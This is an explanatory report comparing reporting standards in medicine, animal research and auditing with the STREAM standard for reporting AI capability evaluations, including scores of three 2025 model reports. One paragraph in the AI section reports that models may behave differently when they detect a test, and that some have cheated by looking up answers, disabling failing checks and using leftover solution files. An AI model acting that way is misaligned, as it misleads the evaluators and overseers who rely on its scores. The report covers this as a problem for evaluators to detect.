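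None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, and Hopewell and colleagues accept that this evidence cannot prove that endorsement caused the improvement. Good journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, and may attract authors who would have written full reports anyway. Endorsement could also mean very little, since the review counted journals that only recommended CONSORT in their instructions to authors, and it could not establish whether editors checked anything. Three of the summary's five authors belonged to the CONSORT Group's executive and a fourth was on its research staff, though they are open about these limits.

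### Journal articles and clinical study reports

Drug companies write a much longer account of each trial for regulators, called a clinical study report. It is the closest medical counterpart of the full study report in chemicals law. These reports generally follow E3, a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common requirements. In a sample of 78 reports, the median length was about 450 pages of text and main tables, plus 550 pages of listings.

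Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues (2013), in *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, measured how much of this reaches the public. Most of them worked at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses drugs for the public health insurance system, which had obtained full clinical study reports for 101 industry-funded trials. They compared how completely these reports, the journal articles and the entries in public trial registers reported 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients. They counted an outcome as completely reported if another researcher could combine it with the results of other trials. For a stroke, for example, this meant giving the number and percentage of patients affected in each group.

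| Outcome | Completely reported in the clinical study report | Completely reported in a journal article or register |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100% | 53% |
| Serious adverse events | 88% | 51% |
| Patients who withdrew because of adverse events | 91% | 72% |
| Symptoms | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life | 57% | 20% |
| All outcomes | 86% | 39% |

Fifteen of the trials had no public report, but they explain only a small part of the gap. For the other 86, the clinical study reports covered 87% of outcomes completely, while the public sources covered 45%. A reader of the public sources would often not have known what was missing, because 34% of all outcomes were from trials with a public report that did not mention them.

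The clinical study reports finished before 1995 gave complete information on only 39% of outcomes, compared with more than 90% in later ones. The ICH adopted the E3 template in 1995, which may explain the improvement, but the older group contains only 14 trials and company practice may have improved for other reasons.

IQWiG could not require companies to supply these documents, and they did not supply a full report for 62% of the trials it was assessing. Companies may have been more willing to hand over their better reports, which would make the format look better than it is. The newest report in the sample dates from 2010, and registers have changed since. Wieseler and colleagues did not examine how often the missing information would have changed the conclusion about a drug.

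### Tamiflu and Study 329

Missing information can change the conclusion, as it did with Tamiflu (oseltamivir), a flu drug that governments stockpiled. Tom Jefferson and his colleagues at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, had come to doubt both the drug's stated benefits and Cochrane's own earlier reviews. They campaigned for four years to get the full study reports from the manufacturer, Roche, according to MDedge's *New data question oseltamivirs influenza efficacy safety*. Their review, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, covered 46 trials of Tamiflu and similar drugs and drew on more than 160,000 pages. Before it appeared, Wieseler and colleagues had already cited work on the clinical study reports for Tamiflu and for reboxetine, an antidepressant, which showed that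 earlier conclusions about both drugs' benefits and harms, based only on published articles, did not hold up.

Study 329 compared the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. A 2001 article in a leading child psychiatry journal concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for them. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using the company's data. MDedge's *Paroxetine found neither safe nor effective adolescent depression* reported that scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). Paroxetine was no better than placebo on any outcome named in the trial's protocol.

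To assess the harms, they needed more detailed records than any report contained. They had the original case report forms, on which trial staff record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the participants. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, these forms led them to reclassify some adverse events. For example, they judged that events listed under "mood lability" belonged in the more serious category of "suicidality", so even a complete table of events under their original labels would have been misleading.

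Correcting the article has taken far longer than re-analysing the trial. In 2012 the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges and allegations that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article. The journal added its first warning, an expression of concern, in 2025. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit to force a retraction because the lawyer who brought it lacked standing, and the journal was still investigating in April, according to Retraction Watch. The lawyer has since filed another lawsuit, seeking a corrective notice that buyers would see before they pay for the article, according to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued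 sale of discredited Study 329*.

### Trial registers and switched outcomes

A trial usually measures several outcomes. If a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one reaches the usual 5% threshold for significance is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers who then present that outcome as the one they had planned to study have switched outcomes. A reader can't detect this from the article, because every number in it may be correct.

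Detecting a switch requires a dated record of the plan. Under GLP, the study plan is that record, but it stays in the laboratory's archive. Trial registers make part of the plan public. Leading medical journals have required registration as a condition of publication since 2005. The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and later post results there. Wieseler and colleagues objected that neither rule covers older trials, which tested most of the drugs now in use, and that the posted results are only summaries.

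CONSORT 2025 asks authors to disclose unplanned outcomes, and a trial register lets other people check whether they have. Without a public record of the plan, a discrepancy may emerge only by accident. For example, lawsuits over the drug gabapentin led to the release of internal protocols and research reports, and researchers who compared these with the published articles found several inconsistencies.

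The register can also hold more complete results than the journal. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared the register and journal results of 202 trials.

| Information | Complete on ClinicalTrials.gov | Complete in the journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |
| All adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Effects of the treatment | 79% | 69% |
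| How many patients entered, dropped out and were analysed | 64% | 48% |

Both documents describe the same trials, so differences between trials can't explain the gap. A likely reason is that the register's form has a place for serious adverse events, but whoever writes an article decides what to leave out. The comparison covers only sponsors who both posted and published their results, so it doesn't show how many ignore the law.

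### A randomised test of the ARRIVE checklist

ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) is the counterpart of CONSORT for experiments on living animals. The NC3Rs, a British centre that works to reduce and improve animal use in research, coordinated the expert group that wrote and published it in 2010. It had 20 items, which researchers split into 38 when they tested compliance. Many journals endorsed ARRIVE, but reporting hardly improved.

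*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a stronger request would work. The trial, IICARus, included 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments submitted to *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015. A computer randomly assigned 845 of them to a group whose authors had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they addressed each item. The other 844 went through the journal's normal process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment.

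The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the normal group and 332 from the checklist group. (The article's abstract gives the total as 762, which seems to be an error.) Two trained assessors scored each manuscript without knowing its group, and a third settled their disagreements.

No manuscript in either group complied fully, but full compliance is a very demanding standard. Even if each manuscript had a 95% chance of meeting each of the 38 items, independently of the others, only about 14% of manuscripts would meet them all. The median share of relevant items met is more informative. It was 36.8% in the normal group and 39.5% in the checklist group.

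The share of manuscripts that described how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%, and no other item improved significantly. Details such as lighting and food can affect an experiment, but an outsider judging the risk of bias needs other information more.

| Reported in the manuscript | Normal process | Checklist required |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
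| Whether those who measured the results knew each animal's group | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Which animals the researchers excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| How they calculated the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.6% |

Hair and colleagues did not run significance tests on these four comparisons, which were not part of their original plan. The difference in reporting random assignment is probably not due to chance, since a simple test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.001. The checklist may therefore have helped slightly more than the headline result suggests. However, manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

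The most likely reason for the small effect is that nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. An author could enter a page number for information that wasn't there, and the manuscript would still go to review. Manuscripts also moved on when their authors hadn't returned the checklist after a second request, as happened with 31 of the accepted manuscripts.

Checking would have been hard, however. The trained assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether the title named the species, but they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the article specified the unit of analysis for its statistics (such as each animal or each cage). An editor can't enforce an item that two trained readers interpret differently. Hair and colleagues recommend fewer, more clearly worded items, starting with the most important.

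They also cite evidence that stricter policies work. Ten *Nature* journals made authors complete a different checklist when they first revised their manuscripts, and reporting improved compared with similar journals. Other studies found that reporting improved when someone assessed compliance during peer review.

### Inspecting the audit file

An auditor's published opinion is a few pages long and mostly in standard wording. It gives shareholders the auditor's view on whether the accounts are fair, but doesn't show whether the audit team checked ten invoices or a thousand. Inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit overseer, read the team's working file, which has to satisfy the experienced auditor described earlier. The inspectors can also question the team.

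Part I.A of an inspection report lists the most serious findings, which are audits in which the inspectors believe the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits listed there. In each case, the firm had already published its opinion, and readers had no way of knowing that the evidence was insufficient.

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. The Center is the auditors' trade body and has an interest in stressing this, but it is right, because a poorly supported audit opinion may still be true.

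The latest inspection reports for the largest firms came out on 13 August 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives a combined deficiency rate of 8% for the Big Four in the 2025 inspections. Deloitte and EY each had 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had 34% and 33%. BDO's rate a year earlier was 60% (18 of 30 audits), according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*.

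The PCAOB has published figures for all inspected firms up to 2024, and Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* gives the figures for smaller firms.

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Smaller firms in global networks | 35% | 26% | No figure |
| Smaller firms outside those networks | 67% | 61% | No figure |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | No figure |

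Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the rest every three years. They choose audits partly by risk, so the rates don't apply to all of a firm's work. They also visit different small firms each year, which makes trends among those firms harder to interpret.

The reason for the fall in the Big Four's rate is disputed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that random variation explains it at 1 in 14,000. The remaining explanations are better audits, a different way of inspecting or a more lenient regulator. The article casts doubt on whether audits improved so much. It notes that the PCAOB published a staff study in 2025 to explain that year's improvement, but released nothing comparable in 2026. By then the PCAOB had what Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest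 audit firms show improvements* calls a "mostly reconstituted board and inspection program".

Low deficiency rates have also been temporary before. In the 2020 inspections, PwC's rate was 1.9%, down from 30% a year earlier, and Deloitte's was 3.8%, according to Compliance Week. By 2023 the Big Four's combined rate was 26%. The published rates can't show whether the auditors or the inspectors changed. To find out, the PCAOB could have a second team inspect some of the same files using the methods of a few years ago, without knowing what the first team found.

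Audits of brokerage firms did much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). They reviewed only 103 audits, so a few unusual firms could have affected the rate.

### What raises compliance

These rates can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. For example, roughly 39% is the share of outcomes completely reported in public, the share of ARRIVE items that the median manuscript in the checklist group met, and the share of audits that PCAOB inspectors found deficient in 2024. The last figure measures failure rather than success, and inspectors had chosen some of those audits because they looked risky. The evidence on what raises compliance is easier to compare, because most of it comes from before-and-after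 comparisons or comparison groups within the same field.

| Measure | Best evidence | What happened | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary checklist | Turner and colleagues' review of CONSORT | Endorsing journals published somewhat fuller reports | Better journals may be the ones that endorse |
| Required checklist that nobody verifies | Hair and colleagues' randomised trial | One item in 38 improved significantly | One journal, in 2015 |
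| Stricter editorial requirement | The *Nature* journals compared with similar ones | Reporting improved | Not randomised |
| Template with set fields | The same 202 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and in journals | The register was more complete on all four kinds of information | Only sponsors who had posted results |
| Inspection with sanctions | PCAOB deficiency rates over time | Rates fell, after earlier falls that did not last | No comparison group, and the inspectors changed too |

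The best-designed study in the table had the most disappointing result. It is good evidence that asking authors for a checklist and then filing it achieves little. The other rows show larger gains, but those gains are more likely to have other explanations.

Among the measures that seem to improve reporting, templates have the strongest evidence, because the ClinicalTrials.gov comparison uses reports of the same trials. It is less clear how much trained review adds, because Yordas scored its own reviewed summaries against the registrants' versions. Clinical study reports follow a template, but a regulator who can refuse to approve the drug also reads them, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

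Inspection has the weakest statistical evidence of these measures, but only an inspector with access to the file can find out that reported work was never done. An author can complete a checklist or template perfectly for work that nobody did. The PCAOB can also fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies, which gives auditors a reason to do the work before anyone visits. The deterrent effect is hard to measure because every firm that audits a US-listed company faces the same threat.

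## Writing the report of an AI evaluation

AI developers have no equivalent of IUCLID, the program in which chemical companies fill in their study summaries. The closest thing to its templates is STREAM, a voluntary standard for describing tests in model reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. That version was still current in October 2025, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

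STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Meeting a criterion's minimum requirements earns half a point, and meeting its further requirements as well earns a full point. The report of an ordinary test doesn't have to meet all 28, because some apply only if people graded the answers, some only if a model did, and some depend on whether humans also took the test. A report on a multiple-choice benchmark with human comparison scores has to meet 20 criteria, and one on a benchmark with written answers graded by a model has to meet 23. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

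The model report itself must contain the information. Developers can't rely on the benchmark's original paper to supply it, for much the same reason that ECHA tells registrants to make each summary stand alone. STREAM grades only reporting quality, so a thorough description of a bad test can earn full marks.

### What to report, and why

| Group | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
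| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | Who might misuse the model and how, which ability the test measures, whether a score could be strong evidence about it, and a sample question with an answer | Why the test is a good measure, which scores would count as evidence, when the developer chose them, and whether the sample is typical |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number of questions, answer format, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers | How the developer chose any subset, changes to the designers' method, checks on the answer key, and a statistic for agreement between graders |
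| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and sampling methods in outline | Effort spent on getting round the safeguards, computing limits, settings, sample prompts and any fine-tuning data |
| Performance (3) | The score, its uncertainty, and results under other conditions or a statement that there were none | Number of runs, figures in words or numbers as well as graphs, and whether any other setting gave a higher score |
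| Baseline (5) | Who took the test for comparison, their scores, time and resources, or a reason for having no human comparison and an alternative to it | Recruitment, uncertainty, incentives and differences from the model's test, or evidence for the reason given |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its effect on decisions, what would have changed it, likely near-term improvement, time to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed | The weight of each test, whether the developer registered its criteria beforehand, when a model might reach the next threshold, and how the developer handled disagreements |

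A score means little unless the reader knows what it is evidence for. Many tests can give good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability or that it lacks one, but not both. For example, answering multiple-choice questions about laboratory work is probably easier than doing the work. A model that does badly on them probably can't guide a novice through the work, but one that does well may also be unable to. STREAM therefore requires developers to give the scores that would "rule out" or "rule in" a dangerous ability. A sample question helps readers judge how hard the test is, and developers can black out dangerous details.

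The format of a test also affects its difficulty, because a model can sometimes pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question from clues in the wording. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in the ProtocolQA benchmark with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but anyone who didn't know about it could draw the wrong conclusion when comparing the result with older multiple-choice scores. Grading written answers is another source of error, because developers often use a second model as the grader, and such graders can favour answers from models in their own family.

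A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it badly, or that its safeguards made it refuse to answer. Readers need the details of elicitation to tell these explanations apart. McCaslin and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues (2023), who found that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, can raise its score enough to rival those of much larger models.

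STREAM recommends reporting the maximum score as well as the average, because the average describes the model's usual performance, while a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. Reporting results under other conditions makes it harder for a developer to publish only its most convenient run.

Readers need a baseline to interpret a model's score. If the people who took the test for comparison were tired or poorly paid, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. Some developers compare their model with earlier models instead. McCaslin and colleagues warn that each model can then look only slightly better than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

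The criteria on interpretation let a reader follow the developer's reasoning from scores to decisions. They cover how long staff had to think about the results, because some developers have allowed only days or even hours before a release.

### How the items compare with a robust study summary

McCaslin and colleagues compare STREAM to CONSORT, to preregistration in the social sciences and to reproducibility checklists in machine learning. The matches between STREAM and chemical summaries in the table below are inferred from comparing their fields.

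| Block of a robust study summary | AI counterpart | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | Model version, and the company whose computers ran it | Well. An early version may differ from the released one, as an impure sample may differ from the product |
| Guideline and its version | Benchmark and its version | Partly. Governments agree on OECD guidelines, but anyone can publish a benchmark |
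| Deviations | Changed formats, dropped questions, different scoring | Well |
| Doses and duration | Prompts, tools and computing limits | Partly. Nobody knows how much effort would bring out a model's full ability |
| Untreated controls | Human or model baseline | Partly. Controls show whether the chemical caused an effect, while a baseline shows how good a score is |
| Validity criteria | Checks on the answer key and the grader | Poorly. STREAM sets no pass marks |
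| Tables of results | Scores, uncertainty and results under other conditions | Partly. STREAM doesn't require a result for each question |
| Reliability grade and rationale | Limitations, disagreements and the weight given to each test | Partly. The developer doesn't grade its own test |

The lack of validity criteria is probably the most important difference. Under OECD 203, a fish toxicity test is invalid if too many control fish die. But an AI developer can get full credit for reporting that its grader often disagreed with human experts, and still rely on the score. In the main international guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government bodies from nine countries and the EU recommend checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample, but they don't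 specify how much agreement is enough. Until somebody does, developers could at least set their own minimum before the test and report whether they met it.

### Problems that chemical tests do not have

A test with weak elicitation resembles a rat study with doses that are too low. The laboratory knows the doses and can raise them, but nobody knows the upper limit of a model's performance, and users often find better prompts and tools after its release. STREAM therefore requires a forecast of how performance might improve over the next three to six months, and also over the next 12 to 24 months if the developer will let anyone download the model.

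Safeguards add a further complication that toxicity tests of chemicals don't have. A model that refuses every question scores zero, but someone who gets round its safeguards might get good answers. Developers can test a version without safeguards, but removing them sometimes damages the model. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical or biological tests. Readers therefore need both scores and can't assume that the version without safeguards shows the model's full capability.

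Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. It usually makes the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. This gives a developer a convenient reason to dismiss an alarming score, so readers need to see the evidence that contamination occurred. STREAM covers contamination only in the itemised checklist at the end, not in its main text or reporting template, so a developer who fills in the template could easily miss it.

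Models may also behave differently when something in a question suggests that they are being tested. The International Network advises evaluators to report any case where a model mentions being tested, but adds that a model may recognise a test without saying so. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers this problem. Cheating is a related problem that is somewhat easier to detect. Models have raised their scores by looking up answers online, disabling checks that their work had failed and using solution files left in the testing environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access and search the transcripts for cheating.

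### A one-line result, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes, "Model M scored 70% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, below expert level, so we judge the risk to be low." The entry below reports the same result under STREAM's six groups. The whole example is invented.

| Group | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The test measures whether a model can find out why a laboratory experiment failed. Novices trying to make a biological weapon would probably need help with this. The test does not measure hands-on skill. Before running it, we told a government institute that we would rule out the ability only if the whole 95% interval was below 60%, the science students' average. We attach a typical question with some details blacked out. |
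| Test construction and grading | Version 1.2 of the benchmark. We used 33 of its 130 questions, chosen at random, after developing our prompts on the other 97. The designers used multiple choice, but we asked for short written answers. Two microbiologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. Another AI model graded the answers. An expert regraded all 33 and disagreed with it on three. |
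| Elicitation | Final version of Model M with its safeguards removed. It refused no questions. It had a calculator but no internet access. We spent 60 hours improving the prompts and attach the final one, with all settings. |
| Performance | 23 of 33 correct, or 70% (95% interval 54% to 85%). Three repeat runs gave 22, 23 and 24. With safeguards on, the model refused 26 questions and answered five correctly. No other setting gave more than 24. Two of the questions were in the training data, and the model answered both correctly. |
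| Baseline | 20 science students averaged 60% and eight microbiologists averaged 74% on the same questions. They had four hours, internet access but no AI, and bonuses for high scores. |
| Interpretation | We cannot rule out the ability or conclude that Model M is weaker than the experts. We are therefore releasing it with our strictest safeguards. A score of 14 or fewer would have supported a lower risk rating. Better tools might add two or three correct answers within six months. Staff had nine days to consider the results. One of six reviewers wanted another test with internet access. |

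A reader can check the interval using the standard error of the score, which is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 33), or about 0.08. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives roughly 16 percentage points either way. A method better suited to small samples gives an interval of 53% to 83%, which leads to the same conclusion.

The threshold of 60% is inside that interval. A model that could answer exactly 60% of all such questions would get 23 or more out of 33 right about 17% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that Model M is better than the students. The result doesn't rule out the ability either, which would require 14 or fewer correct answers. The original sentence also wrongly presented "below expert level" as reassuring. The experts' average was only one or two questions higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

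The small number of questions causes most of this uncertainty. If the developer had held back 100 questions for the final test and the model had again scored 70%, the interval would have been about 61% to 79%, entirely above the threshold. The split between 97 and 33 questions follows the International Network's rule of thumb that evaluators use 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust their prompts and the rest for the final score. But the Network also says that the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

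Repeating the test on the same questions wouldn't help much, because it would show how much Model M's score varies from run to run but not how the model would do on other questions. STREAM's example text doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty. It gives an average of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Judging by the standard deviation in a related example, that interval covers only variation between runs. On a test of a few dozen right-or-wrong questions, the uncertainty from the choice of questions would be about three times as large. A developer who follows the example could therefore report a misleadingly narrow interval and still earn full credit. In AI 800-3, a publication on statistical methods, the US standards institute NIST recommends more elaborate models of uncertainty and illustrates them with the scores of 22 language models on three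 benchmarks.

An assessor can also see from the entry that the expert agreed with the automated grader on 91% of the answers. If the grader was too generous in all three disagreements, the true score is 20 out of 33, or 61%. Leaving out the two contaminated questions gives 21 out of 31, or 68%, so contamination makes little difference. Model M's lack of internet access is more worrying, because the students and experts had access and a real attacker would too. Model M might have scored higher with access, and the reviewer who wanted another test was probably right.

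### The evaluation record

The entry is only a summary, so someone has to be able to trace it back to the evaluation record. The International Network's guidance describes what evaluators should keep:

- the full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its surroundings, along with separate logs of how an automated grader marked the answers
- the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates and all the settings
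- a label for each run that gives its purpose, such as finding bugs, developing prompts or producing the final score
- every setting that the evaluators tried, which ones they dropped, and why

With the logs, an outsider could regrade Model M's 33 answers and look for signs of cheating, which the entry alone doesn't allow. A complete set of labelled runs, like a chemical laboratory's log of failed instrument checks, would show whether a developer had repeated the final test and published only the lowest score.

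An outsider with the code and settings could repeat the test if the developer gave them access to the model, but the result might not match exactly. A model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and different providers may run the same model in ways that change its abilities.

For AI agents, which use tools and take many steps on their own, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends also supplying a list of the available tools, the starting values for random choices, and step-by-step records of typical failures. The final answer alone would not show whether an agent solved a problem or found the solution in a file.

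A dated plan should be part of the record too. The International Network describes preregistration as agreeing on the experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before evaluators start setting up the model for testing. This resembles the GLP study plan, but the guidance is voluntary, is written for third-party evaluators, and has no equivalent of GLP's quality assurance units or government inspectors. An AI evaluation record can therefore be complete even if nobody outside the developer has compared it with the report.

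### Other reporting schemes

Most other reporting schemes cover something that STREAM leaves out. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe a whole model, including its intended uses. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the original model card format for not linking each score to its prompts and for having no dedicated section for safety tests. It proposes cards that give a short overview of a model's results. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who did it and what access they had. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a shared data format for results. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines such data with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and shows readers what is missing.

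| Scheme | What it adds to STREAM | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | A description of the model as a whole | Detailed rules for reporting each test |
| *Audit Cards* | Limits on computing power and access to data, and any independent review | Detailed rules on scores and grading |
| EvalCards | Languages and media tested, links to outside risk assessments, and a procedure for challenging a claim | STREAM's detail on graders, baselines and risk decisions |
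| Every Eval Ever | Results that software can read and compare, down to single questions | An explanation of what the results mean for safety |
| Evaluation Cards | Automatic flags for missing settings and conflicting scores | Anything that the developer never published |
| NIST and International Network guidance | Instructions for running a test, not just reporting it | A scoring system for finished reports |

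These schemes work best together. Evaluation Cards would trace a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to a specific part of one version of the MATH benchmark, the measure used and the organisation that published the score. This would expose many false comparisons, but it wouldn't show whether the score matters for safety. STREAM can show this for a single test, but its free text is harder to compare across hundreds of models.

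NIST's guidance was still a draft in early 2026. The institute's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March. The International Network's document builds on that draft and adds advice on elicitation.

### Objections to detailed reporting

Critics can reasonably object to STREAM's length. Its itemised checklist breaks the 28 criteria into more than 100 items. A developer with ten benchmarks, each with a human baseline and written answers graded by a model, would have to meet 185 criteria, 18 for each benchmark and five for the report as a whole. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences are enough for many criteria and that developers can describe shared methods once. Their template is only three pages long, although developers have to repeat the second part for each test. Ghosh and colleagues argue that forms filled in by hand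 duplicate work and have rarely caught on, and would rather have software extract the information. That should work well for settings and scores, but software can extract reasons only if someone has written them down.

Developers also work to tight release schedules. McCaslin and colleagues hope that a checklist will save time, but they have no measurements to support this. Developers may do better to write most of the entry early. The threat, questions, answer key, human scores and thresholds don't depend on the new model, so a developer can describe them before that model exists. Outside evaluators can also write the parts they know best.

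Developers might complete a reporting checklist without reporting anything useful. When *PLOS ONE* required the ARRIVE checklist but nobody compared it with the manuscripts, only one item improved significantly. STREAM's specific questions, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, are meant to prevent this. However, many items apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has wrongly skipped one. They also had five people score two model reports with a draft of STREAM and revised the wording afterwards, but they don't report how often the five agreed. Specific questions help, but someone still has to compare the answers with the evaluation record.

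The hardest objection to answer is that benchmarks are only one kind of test. STREAM has a few requirements for AI agents, such as describing their tools and what counts as success. But agents can fail in more ways than a model answering questions, and one successful run reveals little about reliability because an agent may fail on the next three. The International Network leaves agents outside the main scope of its guidance. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers told NIST that their findings on agent reliability were directly relevant to its draft.

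In red-teaming, experts try to make a model misbehave by whatever means they can find. There may be no fixed set of questions, so the success rate depends heavily on the attackers' skill and how long they try. STREAM warns that meeting its criteria is not enough for such tests.

They say the same of human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. The researchers they interviewed described problems that benchmarks don't have. People in the group without AI may use it at home. If only the AI group is trained to use AI, the training may also teach them some biology. In a shared laboratory, one participant can contaminate another's samples. For these studies, McCaslin and colleagues refer evaluators to CONSORT, which fits well because many uplift studies are randomised trials. To meet its item on describing the treatment, a report would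 have to cover the model version, the active safeguards and any training in how to use the model.

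## How fully AI developers report their own evaluations

The only model reports that anyone seems to have scored against STREAM were published before the standard was. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, scored three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison. The results therefore describe some of the best reporting of the time, not the average.

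### Three model reports from spring 2025

For most of the tests, two of the three researchers separately decided whether the report met each STREAM criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down why. All three then settled disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first reading of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The researchers sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

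The table shows the best-reported test in each document.

| Model report | Best-reported test | Criteria met at least partly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, with written answers | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | A selection from LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a test of weapons-related knowledge (tied) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

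McCaslin and colleagues require full credit on every applicable criterion for full compliance with the standard, and none of these tests came close. Reporting also varied within a single document. In the o3 report, OpenAI's description of a set of long written questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22 criteria.

Reed and colleagues also scored a hypothetical report that combined the best treatment of each criterion from any of the tests. It would meet 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including eight in full. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for its virology score but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

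No test met the other seven criteria. The most important are a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers may leave out sample questions because they fear helping an attacker, but OpenAI had published one in 2024 with the most sensitive details removed. Leaving out a sample question matters most when the benchmark is private. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and readers can't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning. A high score would be much more worrying if they required planning.

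The criterion of stating what would change the conclusion is harder to meet. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to explain which combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. They accept that this is difficult for a company that weighs its evidence case by case, and would settle for a provisional list.

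People who wrote the standard also did the scoring, which is a weakness. They may have read the reports more strictly than others would, and they acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their judgements. The main text gives no figure for how often the two first readers agreed. Counting criteria also treats them all as equally important, much as Yordas's score did for the fields of a chemical summary. But the more striking findings don't depend much on fine judgement, because anyone can check whether a report contains a sample question.

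### One virology test in two formats

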